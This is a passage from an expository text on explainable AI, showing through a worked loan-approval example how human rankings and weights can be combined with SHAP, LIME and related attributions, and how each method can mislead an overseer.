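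In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to group the features directly. The model reads short descriptions of the internal features, proposes groups, assigns the remaining features, and then merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a group's description and had to pick out the group's one member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size. That test probably favours the automatic groups, since the language model formed them from the same kind of description. When the test used passages of text instead, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

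On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97. These questions have a known structure, though, and an overseer may be looking for a reason nobody expected. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. The method also does not account for the connections between internal features. Patel and colleagues tried a more open-ended search on 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, using a language model to select ten graphs for human review. They found two of the ten interesting.

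Automation saves a lot of labour, but people still make choices that affect the groups. They set the thresholds in Birardi and Paulo's method and the number of groups in ADAG, and they instruct Patel and colleagues' language model on which features to treat as irrelevant.

### When a group helps an overseer

Grouping is useful when several features carry similar information. Suppose the bank had recorded the applicant's location twice, as a postcode and as the nearest branch, and the 15 points were split between them as +9 and +6. Missed payments, at +10, would then rank first. Grouping the two features as "location" restores the +15 and shows the officer how much the applicant's address matters. Similarly, when a model stores race as several yes-or-no features, Hwang and colleagues add up their scores to estimate race's total effect.

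Grouping features also helps when the individual features mean little to a reader. The score of a single word in a long letter is of little use to an officer, but she can check a sentence about a missed payment against the applicant's records.

A group can mislead the officer if its members have opposite effects. Combining debt ratio and income as "finances" gives +5, which hides the +8 from debt ratio. The officer then has less reason to check the applicant's debts, even if the bank has recorded them incorrectly. If the scores were +8 and −8, the group would score zero and look irrelevant.

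The greater danger is that a reasonable-sounding group name will hide a feature the officer would have questioned. Suppose the bank groups postcode and missed payments as "credit background", with a score of +25. The officer checks the payment record, finds it correct and approves the explanation without learning that 15 of the 25 points came from the applicant's postcode.

The tool can reduce this risk by letting her open a group and see each feature's score and sign. She may not open a group whose name seems harmless, so the postcode should keep its own line if officers have already objected to it.

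## Combining human weights and rankings with finished scores

Once the features are settled, the bank has the model's raw scores and the officer's ranking. It is simplest to combine them after the algorithm has finished scoring. Without changing the model, a tool can then hide or grey out features, multiply the scores by human weights, average human and machine scores, or merge two rankings.

### Hiding and greying out features

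Hiding multiplies each raw score $\phi_i$ by 1 or 0 to give the adjusted score $a_i$:

$$a_i=m_i\,\phi_i,\qquad m_i\in\{0,1\}$$

If the officer hides the postcode, the other three scores add up to +15, half of the 30 points the tool has to explain. The tool could add a line reading "hidden features +15", so readers know that something is missing and how much it mattered. Or it could rescale the visible scores to add up to 30, giving missed payments +20, debt ratio +16 and income −6, but then the list would look complete even though every number in it is twice as large as it should be.

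Greying out a rejected feature changes its appearance but not its score ($a_i=\phi_i$). Lai and colleagues consider hiding rejected features the visually lightest option, but it loses information about how the model works. They suggest greying out these features or marking them with a wavy underline. For debugging, they suggest keeping the original explanation intact and highlighting the parts that match the person's view.

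Their film-review tool had people's opinions on only ten reviews, so it had to predict which words they would reject in new ones. It trained a small logistic regression on the answers, representing each word as a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. The tool then greyed out any highlighted word that the regression predicted people would find irrelevant. Some of these predictions were poor. When participants had named relevant words without seeing the model's explanation, the top ten words the tool marked as irrelevant included "best" and "like". Because the tool greys words out instead of removing them, readers can at least spot such mistakes.

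### Multiplying scores by human weights

With human weights $w_i$, the tool can multiply each raw score by its weight and then rescale the products so that they add up to the original total:

$$a_i=\frac{w_i\,\phi_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j}\sum_j\phi_j$$

The officer ranked missed payments first, then debt ratio, income and postcode. When the tool multiplies the scores by the rank-order centroid weights for that ranking, the products add up to 7.875, so it multiplies each product by 30/7.875, or about 3.81, to bring the total to 30.

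| Feature | Raw score | Officer's weight | Product | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +10 | 0.521 | +5.21 | +19.8 |
| Debt ratio | +8 | 0.271 | +2.17 | +8.3 |
| Postcode | +15 | 0.0625 | +0.94 | +3.6 |
| Income | −3 | 0.146 | −0.44 | −1.7 |
| Total | +30 | 1 | +7.88 | +30 |

The postcode falls from first place to third, although the model relies on it as much as before. An officer who reads +3.6 would expect an average postcode to lower the estimate from 50% to 46.4%. It would actually lower the estimate to 35%, so a removal test exposes the error.

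Rescaling the adjusted scores restores their correct total without correcting the individual scores. This makes them harder to distrust, because they would pass a check of the total alone as readily as real SHAP scores.

The adjusted scores also break the third requirement that Lundberg and Lee set for SHAP, which is that a feature's score must not fall if the model treats that feature just as it did before. Suppose the bank retrains the model, and the postcode's raw score rises to +20 while the others stay the same, bringing the total to 35. The postcode's adjusted score rises by only 1.8 points, to +5.3, while missed payments climb from +19.8 to +22.3. Income falls from −1.7 to −1.9, although the model's treatment of income hasn't changed.

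The formula that turned the ranking into weights also affects the result. With rank-sum weights, the postcode would score +6.2 instead of +3.6.

Negative scores cause more trouble because they can make the total of the products very small or negative. If the officer had ranked income first, followed by debt ratio, missed payments and postcode, the products would add up to only 3, and the tool would multiply each by 10 to bring the total to +30. Income would go from −3 to −15.6 and debt ratio from +8 to +21.7. If she instead gave income 90% of the weight and split the rest equally, the products would have a negative total. Rescaling to +30 would reverse every sign, and income would appear to have raised the applicant's risk by 50.6 points.

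Multiplying feature scores by weights is exact when the model itself uses those weights. *Analysis of Biomarkers from Visual Explorations* (2026) describes a system that scores people for Parkinson's disease from their eye movements. The final score is a weighted sum of probabilities from several sub-models, each with a fixed weight. If a feature contributes $\phi_{e,f}$ to sub-model $e$, which has weight $w_e$, that contribution adds exactly $w_e\,\phi_{e,f}$ to the final score. The bank's model does not use the officer's weights in this way.

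The mathematics of Shapley values also allows weights on whole explanations. In *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019) explain a prediction by finding the training cases that influenced it most, computing SHAP scores for each, and adding them up with more weight on the more influential cases. This relies on two properties of Shapley values: the scores for two separate problems can be added, and doubling a problem's outcome doubles all its scores. Each weight scales every feature's score in an explanation equally, so their proportions stay the same. Neither property covers the officer's weights, which differ from one feature to the next.

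Bhatt and colleagues found that their combined scores picked out more of the important features than plain SHAP in 17 of 20 tests. However, they took the list of important features from a decision tree, not from the models they were explaining, so the tests are weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Averaging human and machine scores

An average mixes the raw score with a human score $h_i$, where $\lambda$ is the share given to the human:

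$$a_i=(1-\lambda)\,\phi_i+\lambda\,h_i$$

The officer's weights add up to 1 and the raw scores to 30, so the tool must first put them on the same scale. Multiplying her weights by 30 gives missed payments 15.6, debt ratio 8.1, income 4.4 and postcode 1.9. An equal average of the two sets is then:

- missed payments +12.8
- postcode +8.4
- debt ratio +8.1
- income +0.7

These also add up to 30, but income has changed sign. The officer said how much income matters but not in which direction, so the tool treated her 4.4 as positive, and it outweighed the model's −3. A reader would conclude that income counted against the applicant.

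*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that scores can also cancel out completely, so that a feature's mean is zero even when every set of scores gives it some importance. If the officer's figure for income had been +3, the average would have been zero, and income would have looked irrelevant even though the model uses it.

Averaging the outputs of several attribution methods is easier to justify, because the methods all explain the same prediction and their errors may partly cancel. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) does this with non-negative weights that sum to 1, chosen separately for each prediction to improve particular quality measures. The officer, however, was not estimating what the model did, so averaging the model's +15 with her 1.9 gives 8.4, which measures neither the model's reliance on the postcode nor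 her opinion of it.

### Merging rankings by Borda count

The tool can avoid the problem of scales by using only the order of the features. The Borda count is a voting rule in which, as *REGroup* (2020) defines it, a candidate's total is the number of candidates each voter ranks below it, added up over all the voters. With $M$ features and rankings $r$, feature $i$ gets

$$B_i=\sum_r\bigl(M-\mathrm{rank}_r(i)\bigr)$$

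Here the voters are the model, whose ranking comes from the size of its raw scores, and the officer.

| Feature | Points from the model | Points from the officer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Postcode | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Debt ratio | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Income | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Postcode and debt ratio have the same total, even though the model and the officer roughly agree about debt ratio and disagree about postcode as much as two rankings of four features can. An overseer would want to know about the disagreement over postcode, but the totals don't show it.

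Adding a feature that the model doesn't use can break the tie between debt ratio and postcode. Suppose the bank adds years at the current address, which has a raw score of zero, and the officer ranks it fourth, just above the postcode. Debt ratio now gets 5 points and the postcode 4, although the order of those two hasn't changed in either the model's scores or the officer's ranking.

Other merging rules give different results. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) lists the mean, median and minimum of a feature's positions as alternatives. The mean and median leave the postcode tied with debt ratio. The minimum, which takes the best position a feature has in any ranking, puts the postcode joint first with missed payments. This rule has an advantage for oversight, because the officer's low ranking can't push down a feature that the model relies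 on heavily.

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) merges rankings from LIME, SHAP and the rule-based method Anchor. One option gives a feature in position $k$ a value of $1/k^2$, which favours the top places. With equal weights for the model and the officer, missed payments would get 1.25, postcode 1.06, debt ratio 0.36 and income 0.17. In the full method, each explainer's weight depends on its complexity, faithfulness and stability scores. An officer's ranking would probably get little weight for faithfulness.

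All of these rules discard the size of the scores. If the raw scores had been +26 for the postcode, +3 for missed payments, +2 for debt ratio and −1 for income, the ranking and the Borda totals would be the same, even though the postcode would account for nearly all of the applicant's extra risk instead of half.

Ranking features by absolute value also discards their signs. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) ranks features this way when it merges the rankings of three models. Income would have the same rank at +3 as at −3. Ranking by signed value would instead put an income score of −12 last, even though it was the second largest influence on the estimate.

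### What a reader can still recover

A reader needs the exact weights to recover the raw scores from the blended ones, and even then it isn't always possible. Here, dividing each multiplied score by the officer's weight and rescaling the results to sum to 30 gives +10, +8, +15 and −3, apart from rounding. This method fails if any weight was zero, and it is a lot to ask of someone reviewing a loan, so keeping the raw scores is far simpler.

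| Display | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|
| Human and machine scores side by side | Both sets in full |
| Greyed-out features with their numbers | All the raw scores |
| Hidden features, total shown | The combined score of whatever is hidden |
| Hidden features, rest rescaled | Only the proportions among the visible features |
| Multiplied scores | The raw scores, but only with the exact weights and none of them zero |
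| Averaged scores | The raw scores, but only with the human scores and their share |
| Borda totals | The model's ranking, but only with the officer's; never sizes or signs |

For the loan example, a side-by-side display could be as plain as this:

| Feature | Raw score | Model's rank | Officer's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | +15 | 1 | 4 |
| Missed payments | +10 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt ratio | +8 | 3 | 2 |
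| Income | −3 | 4 | 3 |

The obvious gap on the postcode is what the officer most needs to look into. The table compares ranks because her weights are not percentage points.

El-Qadi, Trocan and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts*, used real credit data to train a model to predict which companies would default within a year. They ranked its ten features with SHAP, then asked four risk analysts to each spread 100 points over the same features. The model's most important feature was a profitability ratio that measures how well a company uses its assets to generate earnings. Three analysts gave it nothing and the fourth gave it 5 points. Only one feature, a solvency ratio that received 80 points in total, was important in both the model's ranking and the analysts' scores.

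Multiplying the two sets together would have moved the profitability ratio well down the list and hidden the study's main finding. But comparing them doesn't show whether the analysts or the model was right. The analysts tended to favour short-term measures, while the model favoured longer-term ones. El-Qadi and colleagues note that analysts mostly assess companies asking for large amounts of credit, so their experience may not apply to other companies. The model also had weaknesses, identifying only about 15% of the companies that defaulted in data from later years.

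When there are too many cases to compare by eye, a measure of agreement can help choose which to review. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses separate measures for whether two explanations share the same top features, put them in the same positions and give them the same signs. The model's top two features are postcode and missed payments, and the officer's are missed payments and debt ratio. They share one feature out of two, and it is in a different position in each list, so feature agreement is 50% and rank agreement is zero. Sign agreement cannot be calculated because the officer gave no signs. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) collected contributions from people that could be compared with SHAP's in both direction and order. It used a correlation that gives extra weight to the top and bottom ranks.

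### Choosing an operation for the purpose

An overseer who has to find faults in the model should see both sets of scores, or at least the raw scores with the officer's preferences marked. Greying out features is defensible for everyday decisions where a long list would distract people, and it reduced over-reliance in one of Lai and colleagues' experiments. The greyed-out features have to stay readable, and the numbers have to stay next to the bars.

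Hiding features is harder to justify. It might suit an applicant who wants a short list of things she can change, if she can also open the full list, but not an auditor, who may be looking for the hidden feature.

A tool can reasonably use multiplied scores to order the features on a screen. If a model has 200 features, an officer may want to start with the ones that are both influential and relevant to her. The tool should show the raw score beside each feature and hide the multiplied score, because she could mistake a number like +3.6 for a measurement of the model.

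Averages and Borda counts are useful for making a shortlist. The lipid nanoparticle study used its merged ranking to choose features for further analysis and for training smaller models, and neither task requires a faithful explanation of a single prediction. A bank could likewise merge its officers' rankings with the model's to decide which data to check first, but it should not give an officer the merged list as the reasons for the model's output of 50% for the applicant.

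A side-by-side display takes more space and effort to read, and someone still has to settle the disagreement. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) proposes that the person and the AI system discuss the evidence they weigh differently. The loan interface by Nakao and colleagues offered a simpler option, a button that marks an application as needing human judgment. The officer could press it when the postcode is first in the model's list and last in hers.

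## Building human knowledge into the calculation

A tool can also use the officer's knowledge before it produces any scores. She can estimate a score, weight the features, say which features cause others, or restrict the altered cases that the tool tries on the model. The calculation then produces only adjusted scores, so to show raw scores beside them, the tool has to run it again without her input.

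### Averaging a prior estimate with sampled queries

LIME's random sampling makes its scores vary between runs, especially when the sample is small. In an example from *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a limit of 20 seconds per explanation left time for only about 100 variants of a photograph, and three runs of LIME gave noticeably different explanations. BayLIME reduces this variation by combining the sample with a prior estimate of each score.

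The calculation is easiest to follow with one feature, the postcode, and with the same weight for every variant. BayLIME takes LIME's weighted fit and adds a penalty for moving the coefficient $\beta$ away from the prior estimate, so its score minimises

$$c\sum_{k}\,(y_k-x_k\beta)^2+p\,(\beta-h)^2$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if variant $k$ keeps the applicant's postcode and 0 if it has the average one, and $y_k$ is the change in the prediction compared with an average postcode. The prior estimate is $h$, and $p$ is the confidence in it. The constant $c$ is larger when the variants are close to the original case and when a linear model fits them well. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

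$$\beta=\frac{p\,h+s\,\hat\beta}{p+s},\qquad s=c\sum_{k}x_k^2$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the sample alone. The score is therefore an average of the prior and the sampled estimate, weighted by the strength of each. The data strength $s$ grows with the number of variants that keep the postcode, which is about half of them.

Suppose the officer believes the model doesn't use the postcode. Her prior is 0, with a strength of 100, and the sampled estimate is 15. If $c$ is 1, 100 variants give a data strength of about 50, and the score is (100 × 0 + 50 × 15)/150 = 5. With 1,000 variants, the data strength is about 500 and the score rises to 12.5. The weight of her prior shrinks as the tool queries the model more, whereas it would stay fixed if the tool averaged finished scores.

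With several features, the weights in the average become matrices, and a prior about one feature can shift the scores of the others. The officer must also supply a number for her confidence, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the number of earlier data points behind the prior. She therefore has to say how many queries to the model her opinion is worth, and few loan officers could do that.

The prior must also estimate what the model does. If the officer enters 0 because she thinks postcodes *should* not count, BayLIME treats her objection as evidence that they don't. Zhao and colleagues call it "cheating" to choose a prior because the resulting explanation looks good. A prior of 0 would be legitimate if she had seen the model give the same estimate to nearly identical applicants with different postcodes.

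### How BayLIME performed

Zhao and colleagues tested whether BayLIME's explanations were consistent between runs, robust to LIME's settings and faithful to the model.

The consistency test repeated the explanations of the same predictions 200 times and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. LIME's rankings agreed poorly with fewer than about 200 variants. BayLIME did better when it had a prior, which in this test was the average of LIME's scores for similar cases. Without a prior, it was indistinguishable from LIME.

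Some of BayLIME's consistency comes from using the same prior each time. In some tests, its explanations at first became less consistent as the sample grew, because the random samples reduced the influence of the fixed prior. Consistency rose again once the samples were large enough to give similar results.

Zhao and colleagues tested robustness to the setting that controls how quickly a variant's weight falls with its distance from the original case. They compared 5,000 pairs of values for this setting, and the scores changed less when BayLIME had an informative prior.

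The fidelity tests used image classifiers. In one, the prior came from GradCAM, a tool that calculates importance from a classifier's internal layers. Zhao and colleagues removed or restored the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 images and tracked the classifier's predictions. BayLIME did better than LIME, SHAP and GradCAM with samples of about 100 to 400 variants, and its advantage over LIME shrank as the samples grew.

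Another test used two classifiers that attackers had trained to misread any road sign carrying a small hidden pattern. Since the pattern caused the errors, a faithful explanation should highlight it. BayLIME's prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool that searches for such patterns. BayLIME's highlights had overlap scores with the pattern of 0.406 for one classifier and 0.637 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME scored 0.385 and 0.599, and NeuralCleanse alone scored 0 and 0.150. Even the prior that missed the pattern completely was useful, because it pointed to a nearby spot.

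All these priors came from measurements of a model, not from people. The results support using BayLIME to combine two sources of evidence about a model, but don't show that a loan officer's beliefs would improve BayLIME's scores.

A strong but mistaken prior can make an explanation stable and wrong. Suppose the postcode scores 12 in one small sample and 18 in another. With the officer's prior of 0 at strength 100 and a data strength of 50, BayLIME reports 4 and 6. The gap between runs falls from 6 points to 2, but both scores are far below the true 15. The close agreement would reassure an overseer who repeated the explanation to check it.

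Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but reply that a prior is evidence and nobody should discard evidence without a sound reason. That seems reasonable when the prior is the output of a tested tool, but less convincing when it comes from the officer, who may never have had a chance to learn what the model does.

### Weights that divide shared credit

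People can also assign weights to features in SHAP's calculation. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe weighted Shapley values in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* and trace them to the game theorists Kalai and Samet (1987). The weights affect only the credit that features share.

Suppose a different loan model uses just two features. Missed payments add 10 points, a high debt ratio adds 8, and the two together add a further 12, taking the applicant from 20% to 50%. The 12 points are an interaction term, the part of the prediction that appears only when both features are present. Subtraction isolates it. With $f$ as the prediction given only the listed features,

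$$f(\text{both})-f(\text{missed})-f(\text{debt})+f(\text{neither})=50-30-28+20=12$$

Whichever of the two features, missed payments or debt ratio, SHAP reveals last completes the pair and gets the 12 points. Each comes last in half the orderings, so each averages 6 points. With weighted Shapley values, the orderings are filled from the back, and a feature's chance of being placed last is proportional to its weight. If the officer gives missed payments three times the weight of debt ratio, missed payments come last three-quarters of the time and average 9 of the 12 points.

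| Feature | Equal weights | Weights of 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 9 = 19 |
| Debt ratio | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The same reasoning works for any number of features. Let $m_T$ be the part of the prediction that appears only when every feature in the set $T$ is present. With human weights $w$, feature $i$ scores

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in T}w_j}\,m_T$$

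The fractions for each set add up to 1, so the weights can't change the total. A feature that never changes the prediction has only zero terms, so it stays at zero whatever the weights. When a set contains only one feature, the fraction is $w_i/w_i=1$, so the weights can't change a feature's own effect either.

The bank's original model has no interaction terms, so weighted Shapley values would leave its scores at +15, +10, +8 and −3 despite the officer's weights. When the tool multiplied the finished scores by those weights, the postcode's score fell to +3.6. Weighted Shapley values avoid that error, but the officer may wonder why her ranking has had no effect.

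The weights can still make an important feature look minor when the model relies heavily on interactions. The model in the earlier example adds 30 points only if an applicant has missed payments, a high debt ratio and a high-risk postcode. Ordinary SHAP gives each feature +10. With the officer's rank-order centroid weights, missed payments get +18.3, debt ratio +9.5 and postcode +2.2. These scores follow a respectable formula and add up correctly, but they make the postcode look almost irrelevant, even though a postcode that wasn't high-risk would remove all 30 points.

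A larger weight can also lower a feature's attribution. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness example, fever and cough each give a score of 5 on their own but only 2 together, so the interaction term is −8. If fever has three times the weight of cough, its share of the interaction is −6 and its attribution is −1, while cough's attribution is +3. Someone who gave fever more weight because she considered it important would lower its attribution when she meant to raise it.

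Lee and colleagues use this effect deliberately when dividing credit among providers of training images. They give larger weights to providers they trust less, such as one that copies other people's images. The calculation then tends to add the copies after the originals, when they contribute little, so the copier gets less credit. The tool's form therefore needs an explanation of what a weight does, because the officer will probably assume that a larger weight means more credit.

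Changing the weights can affect some features' scores much more than others. Lee and colleagues used census records to explain a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They varied one feature's weight at a time from 1/256 to 256, leaving the others at 1. The score for marital status was fairly stable, while those for native country and family relationship changed most. The bank could use the same method to find which scores depend on the officer's exact weights.

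### How people divide shared credit

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a small decision tree that estimated the risk of a disease. The participants were recruited online without regard to machine-learning expertise. For a patient with both a cough and a fever, the risk rose from an average of 20 to 80. The participants had to divide this 60-point increase between the two symptoms, and could enter any numbers.

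The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the split SHAP produces. A smaller group gave more to fever, which the tree checked first, and an even smaller group gave more to cough.

The tree gives a high risk only to patients with both symptoms. If all four combinations are equally common, learning that a patient has one symptom raises the expected risk from 20 to 40. Each symptom therefore gets 20 points on its own, which leaves 20 to share. Splitting those with weights of 3 to 1 in favour of fever would give fever 35 points in total and cough 25.

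The study supports equal weights as a default when people have no reason to favour a feature. It also shows that people can disagree about credit even when they can see the whole model. But the two symptoms played identical roles, so the study provides little evidence about how an officer would divide credit between a postcode and a missed payment.

A tool can avoid dividing the shared credit. Lundberg and colleagues also developed SHAP interaction values, which separate each feature's own effect from its effects in combination with others. For the two-feature loan model, the officer would see +10 for missed payments, +8 for debt ratio and +12 for having both. This seems more useful to an overseer than a 9–3 split, because she can see that correcting either record would remove the extra 12 points. The display gets longer with more features, though, since four features have six possible pairs.

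### Supplying an order of cause and effect

A person may know that one feature causes another without having a view on their weights. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses such knowledge to decide which orderings count. If missed payments must come before debt ratio in the two-feature model, missed payments get 10 points and debt ratio gets 20, including all 12 shared points. The person can specify an order for just a few features, and the tool then averages over every ordering that respects it.

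Asymmetric Shapley values still add up to the correct total and give zero to any feature that adds nothing to the expected prediction, but they don't have to give equal credit to features that carry the same information. Frye and colleagues argue that equal credit can obscure what people know about causes. For example, if one feature completely determines another, a person might reasonably want to give the cause all the credit.

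Frye and colleagues also estimate the features the calculation hasn't revealed yet from those it has, rather than filling them in independently. This avoids unrealistic combinations, such as a husband who has never married, but it lets credit move between correlated features even when the model is additive.

Suppose the bank records whether an applicant recently lost her job, but its model doesn't use this information. This applicant did lose hers, and her debt ratio adds 8 points to the model's estimate. People who lose their jobs tend to have higher debt ratios, so learning only that she lost her job raises the expected estimate by 5 points.

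| Order | Job loss | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss first | +5 | +3 |
| Debt ratio first | 0 | +8 |
| Average of both | +2.5 | +5.5 |

If the officer says that losing a job causes debt, the tool uses the first row. From the +5, she can learn where some of the applicant's risk may have come from, but the model does not use the job-loss field, so correcting a mistake in it would leave the estimate at 50%. The earlier guarantees about additive models and unused features therefore hold only if the tool fills in missing features independently of those it has revealed.

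This kind of explanation can help an overseer find indirect effects. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features in the causal order, including education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary Shapley values but the largest score under the causal order, because it helped predict features such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

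The right order depends on what the overseer wants to know. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues invented two sets of college admissions data in which men did better than women. In one, this happened only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. Although gender influenced the choice of department, Frye and colleagues put department *before* gender, so gender's score measured only what department couldn't explain. That score was zero for the first data set but not for the second. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two data sets.

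The test relies on a human judgment that department is an acceptable reason for the difference. An auditor checking the bank's model for racial bias could put postcode before race in the same way, and race might then score close to zero because postcodes already reveal much about it. A bank that wanted its model to appear unbiased could choose this order, so the order and the reason for it should appear with the scores.

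Causal orders can also be wrong. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information would cancel out the benefits of their method, and advise users to have an expert check it. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding or deleting single causal links in their census example. Most changes shifted the scores by less than 5% overall, but changes to a few links had a considerably larger effect. An AI system had suggested some of the links from common sense and domain knowledge, so the source of a causal order may need checking even when it is described as human input.

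*shapr* (2025) describes a software package for R and Python that implements these methods and lets users enter a full or partial causal order. For a related method, causal Shapley values, users must also say whether hidden common causes might affect each group of features. The officer may know that job losses lead to debt but be unable to say whether such hidden causes might exist.

### Weights that a computer chooses

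*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) weights a feature's contribution by how many other features have already been revealed. It doesn't assign weights to individual features, so it isn't a method for using the officer's weights. Ordinary SHAP gives a feature's contribution equal weight however many others have been revealed, while WeightedSHAP can give it more weight when few others are known, or when nearly all of them are.

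The two-feature loan model has two stages, because a feature can be added first or second. Missed payments add 10 points if they come first and 22 if they come second. Debt ratio adds 8 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second. WeightedSHAP must use the same stage weights for both features, so the officer can't use them to favour missed payments. If it puts all the weight on the second stage, the scores are +22 and +20, which add up to 42 although the estimate rose by only 30.

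A computer tries several sets of weights and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen measure. Kwon and Zou tried 13 sets and measured error by revealing features from the highest-scoring to the lowest, adding up how far the expected prediction was from the real one at each step. In a simulation with 100 correlated features, WeightedSHAP reduced this error from 1.65 to 0.77. On real data, it also found influential features faster than SHAP.

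Kwon and Zou consider the incorrect total unimportant because they mainly want to rank the features correctly. That may suit a developer choosing features for a smaller model, but the scores could mislead a loan officer who reads them as percentage points. People still have some influence over WeightedSHAP because someone chooses the measure, but no one specifies which features matter.

The term "weighted Shapley values" can be confusing because it has two meanings. *FW-Shapley* (2025) uses it for weights based on the number of features in a set, while Lee and colleagues use it for weights on individual features. A bank buying an attribution tool should ask which kind of weight the tool uses.

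### Limiting the cases that the tool tries

Human knowledge can also shape the altered cases from which a tool learns. Random changes can produce impossible cases, and the model's response to them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. In *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) let experts restrict the changes made by LORE. This tool creates a "neighbourhood" of cases similar to the original, fits a decision tree to the model's predictions for them, and explains the original prediction with if-then rules instead of scores. The researchers note that LIME could also benefit, but that its software would need substantial changes.

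The experts' restrictions are either hard constraints, which rule out impossible cases, or soft constraints, which make some changes more likely than others. For a model that classified the movements of fishing vessels, a hard constraint kept each vessel's minimum speed from exceeding its median speed, and the tool discarded or corrected any case that broke this rule. Soft constraints made the tool more likely to change the features that best distinguished the predicted type of movement from the others.

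Another model predicted COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces from infections and people's movements over the previous six weeks. Randomly changing these inputs could make infections jump from the lowest level to the highest in one week. Cappuccio and colleagues instead generated sequences using the probability of moving from one level to another, so that most changes were gradual.

Much of this knowledge came from data. Cappuccio and colleagues calculated the COVID-19 probabilities from the model's training data. They used decision trees to find the important vessel features because the relationships were too complex for experts to state precisely. The experts mainly identified what made a case realistic.

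Cappuccio and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to turn written descriptions of the constraints into code that generated cases. For each of 15 COVID-19 examples, ChatGPT's code produced 100 cases that stayed similar to the original but varied enough to change the model's predictions. People still had to reword their requests and check the code, which takes skills that a loan officer may not have.

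Cappuccio and colleagues report that domain knowledge improved the quality of the generated cases across the two case studies. More realistic cases should make an explanation more relevant to the applications an officer normally handles. They don't necessarily make it better at exposing faults, because the model may go wrong on rare or strange cases.

Constraints can also prevent a tool from telling two features apart. Suppose someone sets LIME to treat high-risk postcodes and low incomes as always occurring together, so it switches the applicant's postcode and income on or off as a pair. LIME can then measure only their combined effect, which is +12 points. Its usual fitting method favours small coefficients, so it would give each feature about +6 instead of +15 for postcode and −3 for income. The officer would underestimate the postcode's effect and wrongly conclude that this applicant's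 income had counted against her. Every prediction in the sample would be genuine, but the sample could not reveal the mistake because it would contain no case with only one of the two features switched off.

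## Using the input to change the model

These ways of adjusting an explanation leave the bank's model unchanged. The bank could instead treat the officer's objection as a correction and change the model until the postcode's raw score falls. This can alter the estimate for every applicant, so the bank needs better grounds for trusting her objection than it would need to change only the displayed explanation.

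The crudest correction is to delete the postcode column and retrain the model. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (2024) describes a tool that lets health experts exclude a variable or limit its range in a model that predicts diabetes. The tool then retrains the model and shows them how its accuracy changed. Three studies with 174 health experts found that those with more experience in their field were more confident and effective at making such changes by hand.

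Deleting a feature removes it for everyone, though, and the officer may object to it only in some applications.

### Correcting one case at a time

In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects the model's reasons as well as its answers. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built it on active learning, in which an algorithm picks the unlabelled cases that would be most informative and asks a person to label them. Their version is called CAIPI, after the caipirinha, because it is made with LIME. It repeats these steps:

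1. The tool fits a model to the cases that already have labels.
2. It picks an informative new case and shows the person the model's prediction with a LIME explanation.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation relies on irrelevant features, she marks those features.
4. For each marked feature, the tool makes several copies of the case, changes that feature in each copy and keeps the label the same.
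5. It adds the case and its copies to the training data and refits the model.

Suppose the case is an old loan that ended in default. The model correctly predicts the default, but the postcode has the highest score, so the officer marks it as irrelevant. The tool makes ten copies of the application with different postcodes and labels them all "default". These copies are counterexamples to the model's use of the postcode, because the label stays the same when the postcode changes.

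Teso and Kersting allow replacement values to be random or taken from other cases with the same label. Here, using other defaulters' postcodes would preserve the link between postcode and default that the officer wants to break, because defaulters come from high-risk areas more often than the average applicant does.

Teso and Kersting report that corrections can improve both predictions and explanations in text and image tasks. However, when a prediction is wrong, the user gives only the right label, because the method assumes that the explanation must be wrong too. This assumption can be wrong, since a mistaken payment record can lead to a wrong prediction even when the model's reasons are sound. And if the model did go wrong because of the postcode, the officer cannot mark it.

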